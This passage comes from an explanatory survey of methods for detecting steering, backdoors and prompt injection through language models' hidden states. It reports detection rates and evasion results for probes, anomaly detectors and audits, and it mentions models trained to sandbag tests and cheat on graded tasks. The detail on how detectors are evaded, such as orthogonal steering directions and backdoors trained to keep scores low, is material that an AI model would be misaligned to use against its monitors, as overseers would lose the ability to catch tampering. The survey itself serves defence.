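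The biggest assumption is that the defender knows v. If hidden states vary equally in every direction, the ratio is proportional to the cosine similarity between the attacker's direction and the probe's. At a similarity of 0.5, a ratio of 3 drops to 1.5, and the probe detects only 44% of steered requests at a 5% false positive rate. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe flags steered requests no more often than harmless ones. Models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report steering had a similar weakness and almost never detected vectors far from those in their training.

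### Probes against prepared images

Bissenali and colleagues tested probes against their own prepared image borders, which affect the model much as an added steering vector would. They measured the hidden state at the prompt's last token along one direction at a time. An alarm went off when the measurement left the normal range for the same border before preparation, allowing 5% false alarms.

| Test | Share of 96 prompts flagged |
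|---|---|
| Prepared border, probe on the direction it targets | 91–100% |
| Prepared border, probe on a random direction (median of 100) | 6–49% |
| Border of random noise of equal size | At most 7% |

The noise border served as a control. It changed the pixels as much as the prepared borders could but caused barely more alarms than the 5% allowance, so the probe was responding to the steering and not just to an odd-looking image. In some cases the random directions did better than the simple theory predicts, perhaps because the borders also moved the hidden states in other ways.

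A probe for one persona, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", often flagged image borders made for another persona, because the persona directions overlapped. A small set of probes might therefore catch some attacks the defender didn't anticipate. However, the tests used only one model, and the harmless images all had the same kinds of border as the attacks. Thresholds could be harder to set for photographs from ordinary users.

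In the same experiment, the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly when there was no attack, with an AUROC of 0.99. Adding a border that suppresses refusal lowered the AUROC to 0.55, barely better than guessing, because the attack changed the quantity that the probe measured. As in the toy model of refusal, the harmful requests then scored close to the harmless average, so a probe that flags high scores would miss them.

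An operator could compare a text filter's classification of a request with the request's score along the refusal direction. If the filter classifies the request as clearly harmful but the score is typical of a harmless request, something has probably interfered with the refusal. A clever jailbreak prompt could cause the same mismatch, which an operator would also want to know about.

Knowing the direction can also help to undo an attack. Bissenali and colleagues held the hidden states at their usual average along the attacked direction while the model processed the input and wrote its answer:

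| Border | Measure | No attack | Attack | Attack with direction held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona | Misaligned answers | 0.5% | 66.6% | 4.9% |
| Refusal of ordinary questions | Accuracy on image questions | 65.6% | 4.2% | 57.8% |

Fixing the direction that the other border targeted left most of the damage in place, which confirms that each attack worked through its own direction. Without an attack, fixing a direction had almost no effect on either measure. But an operator probably couldn't keep the refusal direction fixed all the time, because the model may need to move along it to refuse harmful requests.

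Shifting the image by two pixels or cropping it slightly also weakened these borders, lowering the harmfulness score from 0.57 to at most 0.15, because the border no longer lined up with the model's image patches. Future attacks may overcome this, since Bissenali and colleagues call developing borders that survive such shifts a natural next step.

### Detecting content and detecting tampering

The refusal probe failed partly because it wasn't designed to detect tampering. A content probe estimates a property of the request or answer, such as whether it concerns a crime, while a tampering probe estimates whether something has moved the hidden states away from what the input would normally produce. Developers train a content probe on different texts, but they can train a tampering probe on the same text with and without altered hidden states.

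| Situation | Content probe | Tampering probe |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with a crime | Should flag it | Should not flag it |
| An intruder steers a comparison of bids | Has no harmful content to flag | Should flag it, if it covers that direction |
| An intruder suppresses refusal of a harmful request | May miss it | Should flag it, if it covers that direction |
| The operator steers the model's tone | Has no harmful content to flag | May flag it, although the change is authorised |

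In the last case, the operator can reduce false alarms by setting the threshold on traffic that already includes the authorised steering.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers either added a random vector to a hidden state of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it, choosing at random each time. The visible text gave no clue to the choice, but a monitor built as a small adapter to the model still identified whether the vector had been added or subtracted. Hidden states can thus reveal a manipulation that leaves no trace in the prompt. Every example contained the vector, however, so the test didn't measure whether the monitor could distinguish altered states from normal ones.

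### Probes for hijacked agents

Most tests of probes in AI agents use injected instructions. These attacks arrive as text and change the agent's hidden states when the model processes that text. A probe that catches them is therefore detecting the text's content, though the experiments still help decide where and when to measure hidden states.

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models as banking assistants in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. In 576 scenarios, the data an agent retrieved contained an attacker's instructions. The researchers trained probes to distinguish hijacked runs from normal ones, both when the model had just received a tool's result and when it committed to its next function call. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

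| Model | After the tool's result | At the function call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.7% | 67.0% |

Measuring earlier worked better for all three, and it leaves time to stop a payment before the agent makes it. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, where the signal was strongest around the marker that opens the model's reply and weaker once the model had written its tool call.

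Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler detector, which measures each new state's cosine similarity to the direction from the average normal state to the average hijacked state. The trained probes did better on seven of the nine models. On GLM-4-9B, for example, they caught 87% of hijacked runs, while the simpler detector caught 26%. One possible reason, as in the matched-filter example, is that a difference of averages doesn't account for how much each coordinate normally varies.

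The study also tested an LLM judge, a language model that screens for attacks. The judge did almost nothing to stop them. The attacks hijacked Qwen3-14B in 83.9% of scenarios with the judge and 81.9% without it, and the figures for Mistral-7B were 99.1% and 99.7%, respectively. The probes' much better results are not directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues tested the probes on recordings of finished runs but counted how many attacks succeeded with the judge in place. Even a probe that sorts recordings well would stop attacks only if the system responded suitably to its alarms.

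Dong and colleagues tested one such response. When their probe gave a high score, the system inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. This is better evidence that probes can protect an agent, although the test of the judge used different tasks and models.

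The banking probes for three of the nine models may have detected the injected text rather than the model's decision to obey it. Every attack on those three models succeeded, so their normal runs must have come from conversations without an injection. Dong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training their probes to detect whether the latest tool result contains an injection, whatever the agent does next. They tested the probes on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training, and the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters.

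Their probe for Qwen3-8B also worked on other models' conversations. When the researchers ran the recorded text through Qwen3-8B and applied the probe to the resulting hidden states, it was about as accurate as each model's own probe. A company that uses a closed model could therefore screen for injections with a small open one. But this would not detect tampering with the closed model's vectors, because the small model would compute clean vectors from the same text.

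### When a probe learns the wrong thing

A high AUROC can be misleading if the attacks in a test differ from the harmless examples in some irrelevant way. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious banners in screenshots that an AI agent uses to browse the web. It scored 0.998 against clean screenshots. When the researchers replaced the malicious text with gibberish in the same font, colour and position, the probe could not reliably tell the two kinds of banner apart, so it may mostly have learned to detect banners. The comparison used only 20 pairs, so the probe may still have a moderate ability to recognise malicious text.

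Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar problem in text agents. Their classifier used seven simple facts about a conversation, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test without using the model's hidden states or the words in the conversation. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer, so a probe can score well by learning when attacks tend to happen.

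To correct this, the researchers added harmless examples that closely matched the attacks. Some came from the same point in the same task without the injection, and others had a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows median results for six models at the default threshold, where the probe flags anything it rates as more likely than not to be an attack.

| Input | Familiar applications: usual training | Familiar applications: matched examples | New applications: usual training | New applications: matched examples |
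|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% flagged | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new training removed most false alarms, but it also made the probe miss many more plain-text attacks in new applications. The threshold caused some of these misses. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones, compared with 79% and 80% for the usual probe.

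The threshold also determines how many tool outputs a probe sends to a slower second check. At the default setting, the usual probe would send about 315,000 of every million, and the improved one about 74,000. If each check takes one second, that is about 88 hours of checking for the usual probe and 21 for the improved one.

Developers of tampering probes could use the same method. They could train the Halden probe on the same bids with and without a steering vector, and add examples with random vectors of equal size. If they trained it only on the two sets of written instructions, the probe might learn to recognise the instruction to favour Halden, which wouldn't be there in a real attack.

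### Combining probes into rules

A single probe for a broad category such as "cybercrime" can fail to distinguish a discussion of a crime from an attempt to commit it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) detects narrower activities, which it calls cognitive elements, and uses logical rules to combine the detections. Its 23 elements include making a threat, building trust, creating content and discussing taxes.

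To collect training data for one element, the developers give the model hundreds of short texts that illustrate it and ask the model to think about the element while revising each text. They record the attention outputs of several layers for every token the model writes. A small neural network then learns to estimate which elements are present at each token. This network is more complex than a linear probe, but it too detects only what its developers specified in advance.

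The rule for phishing is:

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information).

The rule applies if the model writes an email telling customers to click a link. A conversation about personal information alone does not trigger it, because the model isn't creating content for someone. The elements can occur at different points in the conversation. When a rule applies, the system can stop the answer, replace it or steer the model away from it, and a reviewer can see which tokens triggered the alarm. Operators can change the rules without retraining the detector, as long as the new rules use existing elements.

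In tests on Mistral-7B, the rules had an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse. Their false-positive rates were at most 2%, even on harmless conversations about closely related subjects. A comparable classifier trained on whole categories of misuse had an average false-positive rate of 7%, and 35% for phishing. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model needed for each token, an increase of less than 1%.

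GAVEL did less well on ordinary conversations, flagging 0.8% of one public collection and 8.8% of another, which would be far too many for a busy service to review by hand. GPT-4.1 wrote both the misuse conversations and the training texts, so real misuse could look different from either.

Rozenfeld and colleagues found that GAVEL and GPT-4, used as a judge, performed about equally well on plain conversations. When harmless chatter diluted the harmful material, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. In another test, where a model worked self-promotion into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of the conversations and GPT-4 detected 24%. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might be a much better judge.

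The researchers hope that defenders will share rules for AI models as they already do for Snort and YARA, widely used tools for detecting network attacks and malicious software. *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (SC Media, July 2026) reported that GAVEL would appear at the Black Hat USA security conference, but described it as still a research project.

GAVEL is a content detector, so it could catch tampering that leads a model to write a phishing email. It has no rule for an unfair comparison of bids, and a rule about recommending suppliers would flag honest comparisons too. Someone who can alter the vectors might also suppress the elements a rule requires. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect suppression to be difficult when an element is essential to the harmful task, as threats are to some scams, but they leave the question to future work.

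## Anomaly detectors fitted to ordinary traffic

A defender can fit an anomaly detector using only ordinary traffic, while a probe requires examples of the behaviour an attack would cause or a good guess at the direction the attack would use. The detector measures how hidden states usually vary and flags those that depart from the pattern, so it can catch an attack that nobody anticipated. But it is much less sensitive than a probe for the right direction, because it picks up harmless variation in every direction at once.

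### The cost of not knowing the direction

A common anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance. If ordinary hidden states have average μ and covariance Σ, the squared distance of a hidden state h is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

When the coordinates vary independently, this means dividing each coordinate's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. If the earlier two coordinates, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2, each differ from their averages by 0.6, they contribute (0.6/0.2)² = 9 and (0.6/2)² = 0.09.

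The Mahalanobis score sums ordinary variation across all coordinates, which can hide an attack when there are thousands of them. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 independent and equally noisy coordinates, and an attacker shifts it by three standard deviations along one direction. A probe matched to that direction catches 91% of these attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The Mahalanobis score adds up 4,096 squared terms, each averaging 1 in ordinary traffic, so the total averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. The attack raises the average total by 3² = 9, about a tenth of that standard deviation.

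For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold has to be about 150 above the average, and an extra 9 hardly helps a request to reach it. The detector flags about 6% of the attacks, barely more than the 5% of harmless requests it flags anyway. Leaving out irrelevant coordinates helps, as long as those that remain contain the whole shift:

| What the score covers | Attacks detected at 5% false positives |
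|---|---|
| All 4,096 coordinates | 6% |
| 100 coordinates | 16% |
| 10 coordinates | 48% |
| The attacked direction alone (matched probe) | 91% |

The full score would detect a hidden-state shift of about 17 standard deviations as reliably as the matched probe detects a shift of three.

Attacks are easier to detect in real hidden states than in this calculation. Real hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so an attack that moves them where they rarely go can stand out. Not knowing the direction still hurt detection for Bissenali and colleagues, whose probes on random directions typically missed more than half of the attacked prompts.

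The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate in practice. For 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than an operator can estimate from a few hundred examples. Detectors therefore need a simplification, such as ignoring the correlations between coordinates.

Mahalanobis scores are still hard to beat among methods that use no attack examples. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that they were the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark of seven kinds of misbehaviour by language models.

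### Using the structure of a hidden state

One remedy suggested by the table is to score each hidden state only on the few coordinates that matter for it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of features, most of them zero. For some of the paper's models, it turns about 4,096 numbers into about 16,384 features, but only around 100 are active for any one input. Similar inputs also tend to activate the same features, so the detector can ignore most of the list.

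Their simpler detector sorts safe prompts into clusters and keeps the features that are active most often. For a new prompt, it finds the nearest cluster and adds up how far these features are from their averages in that cluster. An unusual recipe, for example, would be compared mainly with other prompts about cooking, which vary less than traffic as a whole.

Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors to safe prompts and tested whether these could pick out unsafe ones. They trained the supervised probe in the last column on both kinds. The figures are AUROCs.

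| Model | Mahalanobis | Clusters and sparse features | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.972 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.982 |

The sparse features helped on most models, but the gain was often small, and the plain Mahalanobis score did better on Gemma 4. A more elaborate version that learned its own features for each cluster reached 0.904 on that model. The supervised probe did best on every model, as is usual when the test contains the kind of attack it was trained on.

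All the anomaly detectors did far better than the 6% example would suggest, because unsafe requests differ from safe ones in many ways. A steering vector added to an innocent request might change much less, and this experiment didn't include one.

### Using differences between layers

A detector can also reduce noise by subtracting one layer's hidden state from the next. Each layer adds to the previous hidden state, so the subtraction cancels much of the variation between prompts. Suppose a coordinate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, while its change from one layer to the next has a standard deviation of 0.2. A steering vector that adds 0.6 between those layers shifts the coordinate by 0.3 standard deviations and the difference by 3.

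Combining layers also helps a little. Suppose the attack from the 6% example added 9 to the score at each of 32 layers, and the noise at each layer was independent. Adding up the 32 scores would raise the detection rate from 6% to about 14%.

Briglia and colleagues' detector for backdoored code measured only the angle between the states of neighbouring layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3-8B, including that angle. They found that the full difference between the two states separated attacks from clean inputs best, by 2.2 standard deviations on average, and used it to build a detector called Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF).

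To set up LCF, an operator runs 200 clean examples through the model and records the hidden state at the prompt's last token after every layer. The detector computes the difference between neighbouring layers,

δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ,

and scales each coordinate by its usual variation. With μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ as the average and standard deviation of each coordinate in the clean examples, the score for layer ℓ is the length of the scaled vector:

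s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖.

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and 200 examples are enough to estimate them.

A model with 32 layers now has 32 scores in place of more than 100,000 numbers. Some layers normally have higher scores than others, so LCF converts each score into the number of standard deviations, z, by which it differs from that layer's average. It then combines the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance,

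D = √((z − z̄)ᵀP(z − z̄)),

where z̄ is the average in the clean examples and P is the inverse of the covariance between layers. This time the correlations do count. Suppose the scores of two layers usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other exactly average, D is about 4.6, even though only one layer looks unusual by itself. The second pattern is more suspicious because the layers have stopped moving together.

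With 200 examples and up to 48 layers, some of the measured correlations are due to chance, and inverting the covariance matrix magnifies these errors. LCF therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that moves the measured covariance matrix part of the way towards one with equal variances and no correlations. The method calculates from the data how far to move it.

The last step is to set the threshold. An example used to fit the detector looks more normal than a new one would, so Min and colleagues leave out each clean example in turn, refit the covariance between layers on the other 199, and score the one they left out. They choose a threshold that 10% of these scores exceed.

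The detector computes D for each new request before the model writes its first word. If D is above the threshold, the server returns a standard fallback message. In one test, an email came with a simple question about a payment, and D for Llama-3-8B was 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15. When the researchers added an instruction to ignore the question and reply in cipher, D rose to 19.02.

### What Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting caught

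For their main test, Min and colleagues trained adapters for four models, using seven kinds of backdoor that earlier researchers had designed, each with two harmful behaviours. Without a defence, the backdoors worked on about 98–100% of inputs containing the trigger. Two of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and backdoor misbehaved even on clean inputs, and Min and colleagues left them out of their main averages.

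| Model | Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | Including the excluded combinations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The detector missed about 77% of attacks in each excluded combination, because inputs with and without the trigger produced similar hidden states. An operator might notice such a model misbehaving in ordinary use and reject it, but someone relying on the detector alone should expect results closer to those in the second column.

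Unlike defences that repair the model, LCF doesn't need permission to change the weights. After further training on clean examples, the backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B still succeeded more than 99% of the time. A method that compares each word with a trusted clean model did better than LCF on Llama-3-8B, missing 1.3% of attacks, but it needs that clean model and twice the memory.

Min and colleagues then tried LCF on unmodified models with attacks in the text. The table shows how often it flagged each kind of input:

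| Input | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak telling the model to drop its rules | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request with a string of gibberish | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful request framed as role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean request | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

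On the smaller models, LCF responded more to the strange wording of jailbreaks than to the harmful requests inside them. A supervised detector using the same models' hidden states separated plain harmful requests from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the hidden states did contain information about harmfulness. But that detector needed labelled attacks and 65 to 113 extra model runs per prompt, which took 5 to 25 seconds.

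The injection test used 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each with and without an injected instruction. LCF flagged every injection written in plain text on all four models, with false-positive rates of 13–19%. It detected injected code equally well in emails but less well in programming questions, where code is normal. Llama-3-8B's detector caught only 43% of those cases. In one of them, a malicious command lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65. Longer injections tended to raise the score less, so the detector wasn't simply reacting to longer prompts.

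Monitoring every layer matters because different attacks show up at different depths. When Min and colleagues monitored only the third-from-last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 14.2% of backdoor attacks succeeded, compared with 0.9% for the full detector. One backdoor succeeded 70% of the time against the single-layer version. On Gemma-2-9B, monitoring the single layer worked slightly better, with 0.1% of attacks succeeding compared with 0.7% for the full detector, but an operator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to pick.

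### The price in false alarms

LCF changed throughput by less than 0.1% on the two models tested for this. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the rates in the backdoor tests, a service that automatically blocked every flagged request would refuse between 125,000 and 157,000 of every million harmless requests. Few companies would accept that, but the score could still help choose requests for a second check.

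The false-positive rates also exceeded the 10% target, which Min and colleagues attribute to the small number of clean examples. Setting a stricter threshold would take many more. Only two of 200 examples lie above a 1% threshold, and 200 examples are too few to set a 0.1% threshold.

The clean examples must resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. Examples from a general collection of instructions did not work for emails or programming questions. The purchasing department in the earlier example would have to calibrate its detector on bid comparisons and recalibrate it when its documents changed.

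The detector can also miss an attack that was already active during calibration. If someone has added a steering vector that acts on every request, the 200 "clean" examples contain its effect, and the detector treats that effect as normal. LCF can find a backdoor because the backdoor is inactive during calibration. To detect an attack that is always active, the operator would need measurements from before the tampering or from a trusted copy of the model.

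An attacker who knows about LCF can also train a backdoor to keep its LCF score low. Min and colleagues tried this with three backdoors on Llama-3-8B. Under the strongest pressure they applied, 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of the attacks got past the detector when it monitored all layers. When it monitored only one layer, at least 90% of each backdoor's attacks did. Monitoring all layers therefore makes evasion harder, but one of the three backdoors still evaded detection most of the time.

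In these tests, the backdoors came in an adapter and the other attacks came in the text. None of the tests involved an intruder editing vectors on a running server.

### Detecting edits to hidden states and handoffs

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, tested direct edits to internal representations. They built a team of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge) that solved school mathematics problems and passed their KV caches to one another. They assumed an attacker with privileged access, such as control of the software that carries the caches. They added vectors either to an agent's hidden states or to a cache on its way to the next agent, and left the prompts and the judge unchanged.

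In one problem, a 300-gram bag of chips has five servings of 250 calories each. Someone with a limit of 2,000 calories a day has already eaten 1,800 and asks how many grams of chips they can still eat. The remaining 200 calories are 0.8 of a serving, or 48 grams, and the team normally gave that answer. After an edit to the planner's hidden states, the team answered zero. In its written solution, it still calculated 0.8 of a serving, but then stated that only full servings counted. The problem contains no such rule, but the answer was properly formatted and had clear steps.

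The damage depended on the direction of the edits. In one set of tests, changing both keys and values in a handoff lowered the team's accuracy from 87% to between 43% and 50%. Adding random vectors of the same size in the same places left accuracy between 72% and 90%.

Wang and colleagues tried two detectors, both calibrated on recordings of untampered runs. One knows the attack's direction d and measures how far a vector z has moved along it:

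score = |(z − μ)·d| / ‖d‖².

The other detector uses no information about the attack. It measures only the length of the vectors at each layer, which gives one number per layer. It subtracts the usual length from each number, divides by the usual variation, and combines the results into one score. It estimates the usual length and variation with medians, so a few odd recordings can't distort them much.

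The researchers built attack vectors in three ways and added them at different strengths to recordings that hadn't been used to calibrate the detectors. The ranges cover the three kinds of vector, and the cache columns cover edits to both keys and values.

| Strength of edit | Hidden states, direction known | Hidden states, direction unknown | Cache, direction known | Cache, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
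| 1 | 19–100% | 4–5% | 47–100% | 59–85% |
| 2 | 56–100% | 4–5% | 67–100% | 83–100% |
| 4 | 85–100% | 4–17% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 5–100% | 100% | 100% |
| No edit (false positives) | 3–5% | 4–5% | 0–25% | 4% |

The detector that did not know the direction of an edit flagged weak edits to hidden states about as often as it flagged untampered runs. It flagged vectors trained specifically to produce wrong answers only 4–5% of the time, even at the highest strength. These vectors were also the most harmful, cutting accuracy from 87% to between 20% and 29% when added to hidden states. The detector that knew the direction caught all of them at every strength.

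This failure is partly geometric. If an attacker adds a vector of length 5 to a hidden state of length 100, the new length is 105 when the two point the same way, but only about 100.1 when they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are usually nearly perpendicular, so a detector that measures only length can miss a substantial change. LCF scales individual coordinates and might detect more, but neither study tested it on edits like these.

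Cache edits were much easier to catch because they changed the usual pattern of lengths across layers. A likely reason is that such an edit changes several stored vectors at once. Their combined length may vary less between problems than the length of a single hidden state. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results suggest that edits to keys are easier to detect than edits to values. At the lowest strength, the detector without the direction caught 73–89% of edits to keys alone and 18–75% of edits to values alone.

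A strength of 1 is also a different amount of change for each vector, so the comparison between hidden states and caches isn't exact. Comparing detection rates with the loss of accuracy is more useful. For one of the three kinds of vector, the detector flagged 85% of cache edits at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, though these edits hardly affected accuracy. It flagged all of them at strength 4, where accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points.

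Knowing the direction didn't always help detect cache edits. On that same kind of vector at the lowest strength, the detector with the direction caught 47% of edits at a false-positive rate of 25%, while the one without it caught 85% at 4%. The first detector was supposed to have a false-positive rate of 5%, so its threshold evidently didn't generalize to new problems. Unlike a matched filter, it also gives no extra weight to coordinates that normally vary little. A defender who obtains an attack vector should therefore measure the normal variation around it before relying on a probe.

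An operator could run the length-based detector on every handoff, since it needs only one number per layer. The study doesn't address how to respond to an alarm. Discarding the suspicious cache would be a reasonable first response, because doing so restored most of the team's accuracy in Brito and Baquero's tests.

### Comparing a model with a matched reference

Anomaly detection is difficult partly because normal hidden states differ so much from prompt to prompt. A trusted copy of the model would show what the hidden state should be for each prompt, but a company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger may not have one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes building a substitute.

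They begin with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the suspect has a backdoor with a rare trigger, those prompts almost certainly don't contain it. The reference model therefore learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs a different set of prompts through both models and adds up their disagreement over all layers:

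score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_suspect(x))).

A high score means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model never learned. An unusual but harmless prompt can still score low if both models process it the same way.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to reply with Voldemort quotations whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. An AI model wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, except for a few groups that the researchers requested because they were close to a trigger. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7. An auditor could roughly infer the trigger from these two groups, even though neither would activate the backdoor.

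This spillover to related prompts is what makes the method useful, because an auditor is unlikely to hit on the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on 12 suspect models. They measured how well each ranking put the relevant groups near the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Hidden behaviour | Suspect models | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
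| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of political topics | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score depends on a single relevant group about grading criteria. Nearly all of that model's later training was on graded tasks, so the method may have detected the training rather than the cheating. The censorship results were weak, and for one of the two models no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

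The method works best when the trigger has a meaning. Two of the backdoored models were triggered by an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related prompts to search. Their rankings put requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But this evidence is ambiguous, because two clean models can also differ in how they refuse. An auditor could first compare several unrelated clean models to learn how large such differences usually are.

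To use this method, the auditor needs a clean public model to start from, access to the suspect model's hidden states and a separate training run for each suspect. The evaluation prompts must include something close to the trigger, and a person has to interpret the ranking. These requirements make the method suitable for examining a model before deployment. Using it on live traffic would mean running a second model on every request, and nobody has shown that it would catch edits made on the server. Like LCF, it can also miss a change that affects ordinary prompts, because the reference learns that change too.

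Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor by keeping the suspect model's hidden states close to those of the public model. The backdoor had always responded to its trigger, but after each of the six attempts it responded only 13% to 48% of the time. In the 48% case, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who examined only the top ten groups would have missed it. The researchers see the damage to the backdoor as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, though an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works about half the time.

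## How detectors fare against attacks they were not built for

Developers usually test a detector on attacks much like the ones they used to build it, but attackers can use different ones. When the training examples lack variety, detection rates on unfamiliar attacks can fall close to zero. A detector trained on varied examples can catch most runs of a new attack, although it may still miss some attacks almost completely on particular models.

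### Probes tested on new collections of requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained each probe on one public collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

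The probes had mostly learned how the requests were phrased. When GPT-4o replaced only the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o then rephrased those versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". On familiar datasets, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

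Part of the drop may come from the threshold, since the probes kept the one they learned in training. But a detection rate of zero would be a serious failure for an operator whatever the cause, and the usual test did not reveal it.

### Forty attacks on five models

MechAudit-40, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, tests whether broader training helps. The researchers selected 40 published attacks, five in each of eight categories, and fixed the list before examining any hidden states. They ran every attack on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and kept the runs in which the attack failed.

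To measure what an attack does inside a model, the researchers compared each attacked run with a clean run of the same task. They used 500 pairs for each of the 200 combinations of attack and model, or 100,000 pairs in total. For every run, they recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token after each layer. Because the task is the same in both runs, the difference between their hidden states reflects the attack, including any extra text or encoding it adds.

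The differences were typically largest around the middle of Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, but more than 90% of the way through the other three models. The overall pattern across layers was more consistent. The researchers left out one attack at a time, averaged the patterns of the remaining attacks in each category, and assigned the missing attack to the category with the closest average. They classified 33 of 40 attacks correctly, compared with about five expected from guessing. Using the attacks' success and refusal rates instead gave the right category for 34.

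### How the MechAudit detector works

An operator has no matching clean run to compare with a live request, so the detector MechAudit compares the request with a bank of ordinary runs on the same model. It first shortens each layer's hidden state with a fixed table of random numbers, as Activation-DiFR does. It then converts the layers to 21 evenly spaced depths, so models with 25 and 49 recorded layers produce data of the same shape. At each depth, it adds seven summary measures, such as the vector's length and its similarity to the next layer's vector.

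Next, it measures how unusual each of these numbers is for the model:

z = (value − median) / (90th percentile − 10th percentile).

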